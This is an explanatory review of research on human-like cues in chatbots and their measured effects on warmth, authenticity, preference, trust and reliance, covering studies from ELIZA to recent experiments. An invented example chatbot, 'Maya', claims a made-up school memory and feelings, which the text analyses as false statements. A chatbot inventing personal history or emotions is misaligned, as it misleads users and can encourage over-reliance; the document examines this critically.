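# Human-like cues in chatbots and their effects on warmth, authenticity, preference and reliance

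## What human-like cues are and how their effects are measured

A human-like cue, or anthropomorphic cue, is a feature of a chatbot that encourages people to see it as a person. Examples include a name, small talk, a claim to feel something and a writing style that resembles the user's. Chatbots are programs that converse in text or speech, and most current ones run on large language models, which learn to produce language from huge collections of text. Some cues appear without anyone planning them, while developers add others on purpose, often as part of a persona. A persona is a consistent character that developers give the chatbot through instructions or training, and it may include a name, a manner and a backstory.

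Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the chatbot. Human-like cues and this attribution can each occur without the other. One user may read a chatty answer and still think of the chatbot as software, while another may sense a mind behind a bare list of instructions.

Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has to give a talk on Friday, is too nervous to sleep and wants to know how to calm down. A plain chatbot might reply, "Rehearse the opening aloud twice a day. Put screens away an hour before bed. Breathe slowly for five minutes, with a longer breath out than in." A chatbot named Maya, with a small portrait beside its messages, might reply, "Hi, Maya here! Ugh, that sounds exhausting, and it makes complete sense that you're nervous. I'm so sad you're losing sleep. I used to dread speaking in front of my class too. Let me think. Rehearse your opening aloud twice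 a day, put screens away an hour before bed, and breathe slowly for five minutes, with a longer breath out than in. Shall we practise your first lines now?"

The advice is identical. The rest of the second answer consists of cues:

| Words or feature | Cue | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait, "Maya here", "Hi" | Face, name, greeting | Perceptual |
| "Ugh", "I" | Casual tone, first-person pronoun | Linguistic |
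| "that sounds exhausting" | Empathy | Cognitive |
| "it makes complete sense that you're nervous" | Validation | Linguistic |
| "I'm so sad you're losing sleep" | Emotion, and empathy | Linguistic and cognitive |
| "I used to dread speaking in front of my class too" | Personal history, relatability | Linguistic |
| "Let me think" | Show of reasoning | Cognitive |
| "Shall we practise your first lines now?" | Unprompted offer of a next step | Behavioural |

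Some of these cues are matters of style, such as a friendly greeting, and others are false statements, such as a chatbot's invented memory of standing in front of a class at school. A user who objects to the invented memory may have nothing against the greeting.

### Sorting and defining the cues

The right-hand column uses the scheme from *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025), which sorts human-like cues into four kinds. Perceptual cues are the visible features that shape a first impression, such as a text chatbot's name, a friendly greeting or an animation that imitates typing. Linguistic cues are found in vocabulary, syntax and tone, and range from a simple "I", "please" or "maybe" to skilled management of a conversation. Behavioural cues are patterns of action, such as adapting to the user or pursuing a goal unasked. Cognitive cues suggest thought, as when a chatbot corrects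 itself, admits uncertainty or shows a chain of reasoning. Xiao and colleagues also place displays of empathy at the high end of the cognitive cues, because they suggest an understanding of someone else's state of mind.

Each kind runs from low to high intensity, and Xiao and colleagues treat the overall intensity as something designers can adjust to match what the system can do. They built the scheme from earlier literature on robots, interfaces and language technology and ran no user study. They acknowledge that the kinds overlap, as the sentence about lost sleep shows. The scheme works well for describing a whole chatbot but is too coarse for deciding whether a particular sentence contains a particular cue.

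*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) defines the cues more finely. It audits how language models frame their answers to questions from Reddit, using a second language model to label nine cues in each answer as present or absent. The nine cues come from a list of fourteen in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025). Pawar and colleagues left out claims to have a body, to move and to sense things because they thought these could not be judged from text alone. Their list also omits first-person pronouns and claims of sentience.

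Five of the nine cues concern the chatbot's description of itself: personal history, personal relationships, desires, agency and emotions. The other four concern its manner towards the user: validation, empathy, relatability and an explicit reference to a friendship or romance between the two. Five of these definitions matter most for the experiments on chatbots:

- Personal history is a claim to a past, such as a childhood memory, a home town or a milestone in life.
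- Emotion is a claim to a strong feeling of the chatbot's own, arising from its circumstances, its mood or its relations with others.
- Validation affirms the user's opinions, feelings or experiences as legitimate and worthwhile.
- Empathy shows an understanding of the user's emotional state or personal experience.
- Relatability, as a cue, connects the user's opinions, feelings or experiences to similar ones that the chatbot claims for itself.

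Pawar and colleagues instruct their labelling model to mark text as relatable only if it openly invokes a shared experience or identity, with wording such as "I also" or "as someone who". "That sounds exhausting" therefore counts as empathy but not as relatability. In the full sense, relatability is the user's impression that the chatbot shares their experiences, background or way of speaking, and a user may read "I also get nervous" without forming that impression.

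Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's feelings, from affective empathy, which is sharing them. (Cognitive empathy is unrelated to Xiao and colleagues' cognitive cues.) Developers can make a chatbot express either kind. For example, "That sounds exhausting" expresses cognitive empathy, while "I'm so sad you're losing sleep" expresses affective empathy and implies that the chatbot has feelings.

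People can disagree about whether a cue is present even when it is carefully defined. When two people checked 150 of the labelled answers, they accepted the labels for validation in 83 and 87 per cent of cases, against at least 94 per cent for every other cue. The higher figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because most of these cues are rare and a label of "absent" is easy to get right. The word "emotion" also varies in meaning. Pawar and colleagues told their human checkers to look for an answer that appears emotionally appealing, which covers far more than a claim to have feelings, so two studies of "emotional" chatbots may have tested different kinds of sentences.

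### Why people respond socially to machines

People treated computers as social partners long before computers could write fluently. In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword and used a fixed rule to rearrange the user's words into a reply, so it answered "You are very helpful" with "What makes you think I am very helpful?" Some users believed the program had understanding and feelings, even though Weizenbaum insisted that it had neither. His secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The tendency to attribute understanding and feelings to computer programs is now called the "ELIZA effect".

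In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his collaborators at Stanford University tested such anecdotes in experiments. They took an established finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. In a seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people well used to computers applied social rules to them, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. The talk's title became the name of the research programme. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues to give computers a "personality" and found that their 48 participants responded to it as they would to a similar human personality.

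The best-known experiment of the series, from 1994, concerned politeness. People usually give a kinder opinion of someone to that person than to a third party. Students at Stanford worked with a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then displayed text praising its own teaching. Ten of them rated the session on the same computer, and ten on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave kinder ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5, even though the experimenters had deliberately removed almost every human-like cue. The computer had no voice or portrait, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I".

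Nass and his collaborators explained the result by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so people respond automatically to social signals from any source. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, describe people as applying social rules to computers "mindlessly". On this account, a person may be polite to a machine while firmly denying that it has feelings, and a questionnaire about beliefs would not detect this response.

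A later test casts doubt on whether the effect is automatic. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people grow used to it, and predicts that it will fade for chatbots too.

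The failed replication is strong evidence against the claim that everyone responds this way to every computer. It is weaker evidence about novelty, which the experiment did not vary. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume computers share data over a network, and so were polite to both machines. The ratings fit that explanation, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, but comparing two sets of students three decades apart gives only weak evidence. A computer without human-like cues is also a poor test of how people respond to Maya. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts the opposite for chatbots because they are still new and have richer social cues than desktop computers, but both predictions are forecasts rather than findings.

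### Warmth and competence

When people meet a stranger, they judge warmth and competence before most other traits. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, link both judgements to survival, because people need to know whether the stranger intends good or ill and whether the stranger can act on that intention. Warmth concerns intention and includes traits such as friendliness and sincerity, while competence concerns ability. A person can seem high in one and low in the other, like a kind but incompetent doctor.

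McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, drew on nine studies and found that people also judge AI systems on warmth and competence. *The silicon service spectrum* finds the same two dimensions for chatbots. Perceived warmth is how friendly and well-meaning users judge a chatbot to be, and perceived competence is how capable they judge it to be. *Effect of AI empathy perception on employees' prosocial behavior* defines warmth as a user's psychological reaction, not an intrinsic trait of the system. A "warm chatbot" is therefore a chatbot that most users rate as warm.

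### What researchers ask and what they observe

To test whether the name and the sympathy helped, a researcher must first define "helped". Researchers usually measure warmth by asking participants to rate a list of adjectives. Heyselaar's participants, like those in the 1994 experiment, rated how well words such as "warm", "friendly" and "likable" described the session, on a scale from 1 (very poorly) to 9 (very well). The list also included "competent" and "knowledgeable", which measure perceived competence. Both experiments combined all 21 ratings into one score of general approval, so neither can show whether the students in 1994 flattered the computer's manner or its ability.

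Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with someone rather than just operating a tool. A typical survey item might read "I felt that I was talking with someone", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ibrahim and colleagues measure anthropomorphism with four survey questions about how human-like a chatbot seems. They also ask people to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program uses the description to estimate whether "she" or "he" would fit better than "it". Later work has found that human-likeness itself has separate dimensions.

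Perceived authenticity is how far users find the chatbot's manner sincere and fitting for what it is. The item "The chatbot's concern seemed genuine" would measure sincerity, and "Its way of talking suits a computer program" would measure fit. Users could rate Maya low on both and still find it friendly. Authenticity still overlaps with warmth, because Fiske and colleagues treat sincerity as part of warmth. If a warmth scale includes the word "sincere", a chatbot that users find friendly but fake will get a middling score that reflects neither impression.

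Preference is which chatbot or answer people favour, and researchers measure it in two ways. They measure stated preference by asking people what they want, for instance "Would you like a chatbot to tell you how it feels?" They measure choice by showing people two answers to the same question side by side and having them pick one. A person may say they don't want small talk and then pick the chattier answer. People tend to answer the first kind of question with a general opinion about machines, while their choice depends on how the two answers read, including differences researchers didn't mean to test, such as length.

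Reported trust is how much users say they trust the chatbot, as in "I trust the information this chatbot gives me". Reliance is how often they act on its output, for example by accepting an answer without checking it. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) measured the two separately. In the experiment, 56 students ranked twelve items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their value for survival in a desert. They then exchanged views on each item with a computer whose ranking always differed from theirs by the same amount, and ranked the items again. The study measured reliance by how close the students' final ranking was to the computer's. It measured trust in the computer's information with a questionnaire, which also covered how friendly the computer seemed.

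Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their rankings closer to its ranking and found its information friendlier. Assigning the students and the computer to a "blue team" affected neither the students' rankings nor how friendly they found the information. Behaviour and opinion changed together in this experiment, but if they had not, only separate measures could have detected the difference.

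The desert task cannot show whether the students were wise to move their rankings toward the computer's. The computer made its ranking by mechanically altering each student's own, so following it was neither right nor wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong, and researchers need questions with known answers and some deliberately bad advice to measure it. In the following invented example, each chatbot gives advice on 100 questions and is right on 80.

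| | Right advice (80) | Wrong advice (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot: accepted | 60 | 4 |
| Plain chatbot: rejected | 20 | 16 |
| Maya: accepted | 72 | 12 |
| Maya: rejected | 8 | 8 |

Reliance rises from 64 acceptances in 100 with the plain chatbot to 84 with Maya. Over-reliance rises far more steeply, from accepting 4 of 20 wrong answers to accepting 12. Yet Maya's users make slightly more good decisions overall (80 against 76), counting both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because the advice is usually right. If both chatbots were right only half the time and users accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates, the plain chatbot's users would do better, with about 78 good decisions against 65 for Maya's. Readers can't tell these situations apart if a study reports only total reliance, and if it reports only over-reliance, they can't see how many right answers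 wary users reject.

### Comparing the size of effects

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the mean:

*d* = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

If Maya's users rate warmth at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the plain chatbot's users rate it at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 0.8 the figure is 71 per cent, and even an effect this large leaves many people unaffected or affected in the opposite direction.

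The politeness experiments show why sample size matters alongside *d*. The 1994 result works out to a *d* of roughly 1.6, a very large effect, but it came from only about twenty people. Heyselaar's replication found a *d* of −0.03, with a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation. That is consistent with a small politeness effect, but not with one close to the original size.

Studies also differ in whether each person uses one version of the chatbot or both. In a between-subjects design, such as the politeness and desert experiments, researchers randomly assign each person to one version and compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person uses both versions, ideally in random order, and researchers compare that person's two ratings. The second design needs fewer people because a habit of rating everything highly affects both ratings and cancels out. However, people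 who see Maya next to a plain chatbot notice the differences and may guess what the study is about. People who meet only Maya have no such contrast, which is closer to ordinary use.

The two designs can also yield different values of *d* from the same raw difference. In within-subjects studies, some researchers divide that difference by the spread of the ratings, and others divide it by the spread of the changes in people's ratings from one version to the other. If each person's two ratings correlate at 0.8, a *d* of 0.30 by the first method becomes about 0.47 by the second.

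Four views of human-like cues draw on these kinds of measurements. The first is that the cues make chatbots easier and more pleasant to use, because people like dealing with something that talks as they do. The second is that chatbots should sound less human, because a machine's claims to have feelings seem insincere to many users or get in the way. The third is that a human-like manner leads people to accept wrong answers. The fourth is that no general verdict is possible, because a cue's effect depends on the user and their culture.

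## The view that human-like cues make chatbots better to use

Some designers favour human-like cues because people already know how to hold a conversation. Users have to learn a menu or a set of commands, but anyone who can text a friend can ask a chatbot a question and then ask for a shorter answer. A human-like manner also helps people make sense of a machine whose workings they cannot see. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (2026), a review of chatbots that encourage exercise, suggests that users explain a chatbot in human terms because such explanations come easily and are more reassuring than the thought of a vast and inaccessible computation. The review treats this habit as an ethical risk, but for designers it is also a reason why new users don't need a manual.

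Another argument is that friendliness can help users tolerate the frustration of a chatbot that misunderstands questions or gives poor answers. The nervous student who gets useless advice may rephrase her question if the chatbot has been friendly so far, and close the window if it has been curt.

Supporters also expect social presence to keep people talking and bring them back. *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots* (2026) argues that warm and empathetic conversation makes the chatbot feel present, which makes the dialogue seem better and involves the user more deeply, and that this may increase engagement. On this account, trust is only a judgement that the tool works, and social presence makes users want to continue. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a paper on adapting a chatbot's personality to its context, cites earlier findings that human-like cues increase engagement, trust and sustained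 interaction. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* lists greater customer trust, satisfaction and intent to purchase as benefits for shops. The public may benefit too. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, say that chatbots often surpass people at persuasive and empathetic writing, and their article for the University of Sydney mentions countering conspiracy theories and encouraging donations as good uses of that skill.

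Few supporters of this view want as many human-like cues as possible. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports that chatbots improved rapport when given personas from the user's own social group, chosen after a short preliminary chat. It also warns that excessive emotion and remarks about the chatbot's own life can raise unrealistic expectations and reduce trust. *From Fixed to Flexible* recommends keeping the system's "bot-ness" explicit. The version most worth testing is therefore that a moderate amount of warmth improves a capable chatbot that users can plainly recognise as a machine.

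### Adjusting warmth, competence and empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested several parts of this argument by varying a chatbot's manner. They recruited people from the University of Southern California and the surrounding area and analysed the answers of 115, whose average age was 20.7. Each participant talked with Gemini 2.0, one of Google's language models, about one randomly assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

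The researchers varied the chatbot's manner by changing its instructions. For 58 participants, they set warmth and competence each at a minimal, medium or maximal level, which made nine combinations. For the other 57, they did the same with cognitive and affective empathy. Each participant interacted with every combination twice, for 18 interactions in all, and rated the chatbot after every two. The researchers measured each impression with a single question, such as "To what extent do you trust this AI?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For closeness, participants chose among pictures of two overlapping circles representing themselves and the AI.

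The table gives the change in the average rating when a trait rose from its minimal to its medium level. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | – | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Trust | +0.54 | +1.97 | +0.53 | – |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +2.56 | +0.75 | – |
| Frustration | −0.67 | −1.95 | −0.62 | – |
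| Similarity to the user | +0.84 | +0.71 | +0.32 | +0.33 |
| Closeness | +0.60 | +0.51 | +0.27 | – |

Of the two traits, only warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but trust depended far more on competence. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as a result becomes harder to attribute to chance, was 290 for the effect of competence on trust and 20 for the effect of warmth. The changes to the two traits were about equally noticeable. Going from the minimal to the maximal level raised perceived competence by 2.97 points and perceived warmth by 2.83, so a larger change in competence does not explain its stronger effect on trust.

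Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. From medium to maximal warmth, participants rated the chatbot a further 1.08 points warmer, but human-likeness and trust did not rise significantly. This fits other evidence that users prefer a moderate amount of personality. Extra competence still brought small gains at the top of the range, of 0.34 points in trust and 0.45 in usefulness.

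Cognitive empathy increased trust and usefulness and reduced frustration, but affective empathy, the kind in Maya's "I'm so sad you're losing sleep", had no detectable effect on any of the three. Affective empathy did make the chatbot seem more human. It also raised perceived warmth by almost a point at the medium level and made the chatbot seem slightly closer to the user at the maximal level.

Participants did not clearly separate cognitive empathy (showing understanding) from affective empathy (claiming to share feelings), so the results do not clearly support designing chatbots to show the first and avoid the second. Instructions to show affective empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's *understanding* by 0.40 points, more than instructions to show cognitive empathy did (0.25, not significant). The cognitive empathy instructions raised perceived competence by 0.74 points. A chatbot told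 to take the user's perspective may give better answers, which would explain the increase in trust. The warmer chatbot also gained in perceived competence, by 0.44 points, and somewhat in trust, whereas the chatbot with more affective empathy did not gain in either. Perhaps a friendly manner increases trust mainly when it also makes a chatbot look capable, though Kadambi and colleagues did not test this directly.

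Their results do support the argument about frustration, although competence reduced frustration about three times as much as warmth. They also write that high friendliness without competence made people more frustrated. If so, the effect of warmth should have depended on competence, but they report no significant interaction between the two. There is stronger evidence that warmth can backfire with customers who are already angry. According to the American Marketing Association's *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found that angry customers were less satisfied with human-like chatbots, thought less of the firm and were less inclined to buy from it. Friendliness may therefore calm people who are mildly irritated but annoy those who are already furious.

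Some impressions of the chatbot varied with the topic of conversation. In the half of the experiment that varied warmth and competence, people who discussed relationships or their lifestyle rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.09, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed history or biology. They also felt closer to it, though they rated their closeness at only 2.51 on a seven-point scale. Trust did not differ between the two groups.

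The sample was young, and older people, who did not grow up with chatbots, may respond to them differently. The researchers counted more than 2,000 interactions, but only 58 people judged warmth and competence, each giving nine ratings per question. The statistical model accounted for some people rating everything highly, but it treated the effect of warmth as the same for everyone. If the effect varies between people, the averages are less certain than the model suggests. The effect of competence on trust is large enough to hold after correcting for this, but the small extra gain in trust from medium to maximal competence, which was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), may not be.

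Participants could also compare the versions, as in any within-subjects design, so the competent chatbot probably benefited from the contrast with a deliberately incompetent one. Hardly any company sells a chatbot instructed to be incompetent, so the steep rise from minimal to medium competence is little help in choosing between two decent products. Medium warmth is closer to what most chatbots already offer, so making them friendlier may achieve less in practice than the table suggests. The reported values of Cohen's *d* (0.40 for maximal over minimal warmth on human-likeness, and 0.72 for competence on trust) don't help in judging practical size, because they match the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, which here gives smaller numbers than the standard formula. The changes in points are a safer guide. Google funded the work, and three of the authors worked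 for Google or Google DeepMind, so an independent replication with another firm's model would be useful.

### Names and faces compared with conversation

A developer can give a chatbot a name and a portrait in minutes, while a good conversational manner takes much more work. Experiments that test names and portraits separately from conversational manner suggest that these cues achieve little alone and can do harm.

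*How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (Tsai and Chuan, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were common. In it, 168 Taiwanese consumers talked for at least three minutes with a scripted chatbot for the energy drink Red Bull. Half met "Xiao-Luo", which had a human name and a cartoon face, and half met "the Red Bull bot", which had a picture of the product. Within each half, some participants got a sociable version that addressed them by name, asked about their day, used emojis and shared memes to cheer them up. The others got a plain version that gave replies like "great". When the sociable version failed to understand, it joked that it needed a Red Bull, while the plain version apologised and tried again. All four versions offered the same videos.

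Sociable conversation raised perceived warmth from 4.30 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted that the name and face would raise it too, but they lowered it. Xiao-Luo averaged 3.83 and the Red Bull bot 5.33. An earlier test with 103 people had confirmed that Xiao-Luo seemed more human than the bot with the product picture (3.94 against 2.06), so a cue can make a chatbot seem both more human and colder.

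The effect of sociable conversation also depended on the bot's name and face. It changed the warmth rating only for Xiao-Luo, from 3.09 in the plain version to 4.46 in the sociable one, which was still below the Red Bull bot's. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that visual cues are insufficient without suitable conversation. This understates the result, since the name and face went with lower warmth even when the conversation was sociable. Participants also found Xiao-Luo much less entertaining (3.00 against 5.53), and sociable conversation made only the Red Bull bot more entertaining.

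Tsai and Chuan suspect that a human face raised expectations that a scripted program could not meet, while an obvious machine could pleasantly surprise people. They also note that the alternative to the face was a picture of a well-known product, so people's liking for the brand may have made them like the bot more. People who knew the brand better did rate the chatbots as warmer. A plain grey icon would have made a fairer comparison.

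In more recent experiments, faces and names also had small or conditional effects. In *Why should I use social chatbots?*, Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026) showed 180 people, many of them psychology students, conversations with five companion chatbots. Each chatbot appeared in two versions, one with a human name and comic-style avatar and one with a generic name and image. Ratings of human-likeness barely differed (3.62 against 3.56, *d* = 0.10). People were slightly more willing to use the versions with human names and avatars, but this effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age and gender. The content of the conversation made a clearer difference. The most popular of the five chatbots gave practical help with a house plant.

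An earlier part of the same survey counts against the argument from engagement. People's intention to use a sample chatbot correlated strongly with how useful they thought such chatbots were (0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with how human-like they found it (0.07). However, most participants had little experience of companion chatbots, and they were reading someone else's conversation.

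*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which 193 Korean students went through a scripted counselling session with a chatbot called Cure. Cure had either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless device. With either picture, it presented facts about a problem such as academic stress, recounted a painful experience that someone else had shared, or claimed the experience and the hurt feelings as its own. The table shows how close participants felt to Cure, on a scale from 1 to 7.

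| Appearance | Facts only | Someone else's experience | Claimed experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faceless device | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

Closeness peaked at the middle level with the device, but with the photograph it was highest when Cure claimed to have suffered. The face brought no general benefit, and participants judged the device more authentic overall. The peak for the device needs confirming, because the researchers excluded 21 people from the middle-level device group after a suspicious burst of responses, leaving 31.

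In both this experiment and the one in Taiwan, the chatbot that combined a human face with impersonal talk scored lowest. The Taiwanese participants found it the least warm, and the Korean students felt least close to it. A portrait seems to lead people to expect personal conversation, so an impersonal chatbot disappoints them. Adding a smiling face to a plain, businesslike chatbot could therefore make it worse.

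In *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, Hu, Acikgoz and Yu studied which kinds of human-likeness make customers more satisfied. They identified three kinds from consumers' descriptions: looking human, seeming to have emotions and seeming able to act independently. In their experiments, signs of autonomy increased satisfaction by making the chatbot seem more competent. Emotional cues made the chatbot seem warmer, but this warmth did not increase satisfaction in practical services. Physical cues had no significant effect.

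Hu and colleagues then combined the cues. Signs of autonomy raised satisfaction less when emotional cues were strong, because customers took the autonomy as weaker evidence of competence. A further experiment replicated this result. In a banking chatbot, then, chatty sympathy could do harm by weakening the impression that the system can handle the transaction. Kadambi and colleagues, by contrast, found that warmth slightly raised perceived competence. Their participants were asking for information and advice, and people may be more likely to see warmth as part of doing the job well when they want relationship advice than when they are tracing a missing payment.

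### From ratings to choices

These experiments mostly record what people say about a chatbot shortly after seeing or using it. Such reports are adequate evidence that warmth makes a chatbot more pleasant, but weak evidence that people will come back. Tsai and Chuan asked whether participants would recommend the brand's website, and Rüth and colleagues asked whether they intended to use such chatbots. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the duality of GAI anthropomorphism and its joint effects*, measured the intention to keep using a generative AI system. These are all stated intentions, and people who intend to return after a pleasant session may not do so.

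In *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2021) report a field experiment with a clothing retailer in the United States. They randomly varied how human-like a chatbot was when it offered customers cash for their used clothes. Human-like features increased completed sales on average, but they also made customers more sensitive to the size of the offer, which a questionnaire about warmth would probably not have shown.

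How much people say they trust a chatbot can also differ from how they act. Kadambi and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, but did not have them choose between two versions or decide whether to accept a doubtful answer. The half-point that warmth added to reported trust could mean that people would check the chatbot's facts less often, or only that they had enjoyed the conversation.

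## The view that chatbots should sound less human

People can enjoy a warm chatbot and still object to the sentences that make it seem warm. Maya's reply to the nervous student includes an invented memory of school, and critics think its claim to be "so sad" about the student's lost sleep is just as false. They also complain that such talk delays the answer. The student has to read 35 words before reaching Maya's 27 words of advice.

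### The honesty argument

In 1993 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticised what he called the "Humpty Dumpty syndrome", the use of language that gives machines human qualities. He thought it could mislead and confuse people and undermine their sense of their own humanity. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, apply his criticism to language models. They hold that a model that says "I can imagine that feeling" cannot imagine it, because it has neither understanding nor emotions. Users who believe the sentence may trust the chatbot too much or depend on it emotionally. They also repeat an older worry that machines which express sympathy on demand may make people doubt one another's sincerity.

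Some people think it is an open question whether language models have feelings. If it is, the argument is weaker but still applies, because a developer with no evidence that a chatbot feels sad has no good reason to make it say so. Maya's schooldays are an easier case because they are fictional whether or not language models have feelings.

A defender of friendly phrases can reply that nobody takes them literally. When a recorded announcement at a railway station includes the words "sorry for the delay", no passenger thinks the machine feels sorry. If users hear a chatbot's "I'm sorry to hear that" in the same way, the phrase deceives nobody and is at worst unnecessary.

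### Scoring how human a text sounds

The complaint about wasted lines depends on a factual claim, that people would rather do without the pleasantries. To test it, Cheng and colleagues needed to score the tone of hundreds of thousands of answers. Their score, HumT (for "human-like tone"), relies on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 can compute how probable any string of words is, given the text it learned from. HumT uses those probabilities to estimate whether a text reads like the words of a particular person or like the output of an impersonal source, such as a manual:

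1. Take the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Put "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of them in turn, and have GPT-2 compute the probability of each result.
3. Repeat the computation 100 times and average the results, to even out noise.
4. Add the probabilities for "He said" and "She said", divide by the probability for "It said", and take the natural logarithm.

In symbols, for a text *s*:

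HumT(*s*) = ln [ (P("He said" + *s*) + P("She said" + *s*)) / P("It said" + *s*) ]

As an invented example, if GPT-2 gave "He said Hello!" a probability of 4 in a million, "She said Hello!" 2 in a million and "It said Hello!" 1 in a million, the ratio of the first two combined to the third would be 6. The HumT score of "Hello!" is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.8. A line of computer code would fit better after "It said", and if its ratio were 0.5, it would score about −0.7.

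Cheng and colleagues treat scores above zero as human-like. But the formula compares two personal phrases with one impersonal phrase, so a text that fitted all three equally well would score 0.7, not zero. This offset is the same for every text, so it does not affect a test of preferences, which only needs to compare two answers.

Texts with more pronouns, especially "I", and friendly words tend to score higher, while longer texts and those with more analytical language, long words and numbers tend to score lower. To check the score against human judgement, four students labelled 120 texts as human-like or not. They agreed substantially with one another, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores. But the students already knew the project, so outsiders would have been a stronger check.

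HumT measures how human-like a text's tone is, regardless of whether the text is true. Cheng and colleagues list "Sorry, but I don't have a physical form" as an example of high human-like tone, even though it is an honest thing for a chatbot to write. The score is therefore better suited to testing the complaint about pleasantries than the complaint about honesty.

### What goes with a human-like tone

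Cheng and colleagues changed the opening phrases to build similar scores, which they call SocioT, for four social impressions. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with HumT.

| Impression | Phrases that raise the score | Phrases that lower it | Correlation with HumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My wife said" | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
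| Warmth | "The mentor said", "The lover said" | "The enemy said", "The dictator said" | 0.45 |
| Status | "He commanded", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He asked" | −0.80 |

They warn that the closeness and warmth these figures show may encourage people to rely on a system that cannot care about them. They also warn that a feminine, low-status tone may reinforce the stereotype of the obliging female assistant.

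GPT-2 produced both scores in every correlation, with no ratings from users. The correlations show that certain ways of writing occur together in the text GPT-2 learned from, which is weaker evidence about how readers would see a chatbot. For example, when Kadambi and colleagues asked users, the warmer chatbot seemed slightly more capable, whereas the result for status might suggest the opposite, since people usually judge high-status groups to be competent. The same caution applies to *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), which scores chatbots' replies to everyday moral questions in the same way and treats a high score as a sign that the reply encourages users to humanise the system.

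### Which answers people chose

Cheng and colleagues studied people's preferences using five existing datasets of paired answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer was preferred. One dataset comes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, and another, PRISM, comes from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. In all five datasets, the preferred answers had a lower average HumT score than the others.

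The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4 per cent. The paper reports average scores of 0.08 for preferred answers and 0.04 for the others, but the labels seem to be swapped, since these figures would make the preferred answers more human-like and contradict the paper's conclusion. If the labels are switched back, the ratios behind the scores are about 1.04 for preferred answers and 1.08 for the others, a difference of close to 4 per cent.

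Greetings were the exception. When a PRISM user simply said hello, the preferred replies were 3 per cent more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Chatbot Arena data, by contrast, the preferred answers were less human-like even for life advice and creative writing.

A 4 per cent gap is small, and with so many answers even a trivial difference reaches statistical significance. Cheng and colleagues argue that the gap still matters because it appears consistently even though quality, safety and clarity also influence people's choices. But those other influences could be producing the gap. When one user asked how to make a piece of code asynchronous, the rejected answer was "No problem, I can help you with that!" and the preferred one listed several ways to do it. The rejected answer was friendlier, but it also failed to answer the question. Length could have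 a similar effect, since longer answers tend to have lower HumT scores and people may choose them because they contain more.

Only three of the five datasets show people choosing between answers from chatbots. In Stanford Human Preferences, the answers are Reddit comments written by people, and in UltraFeedback, the ratings come from GPT-4.

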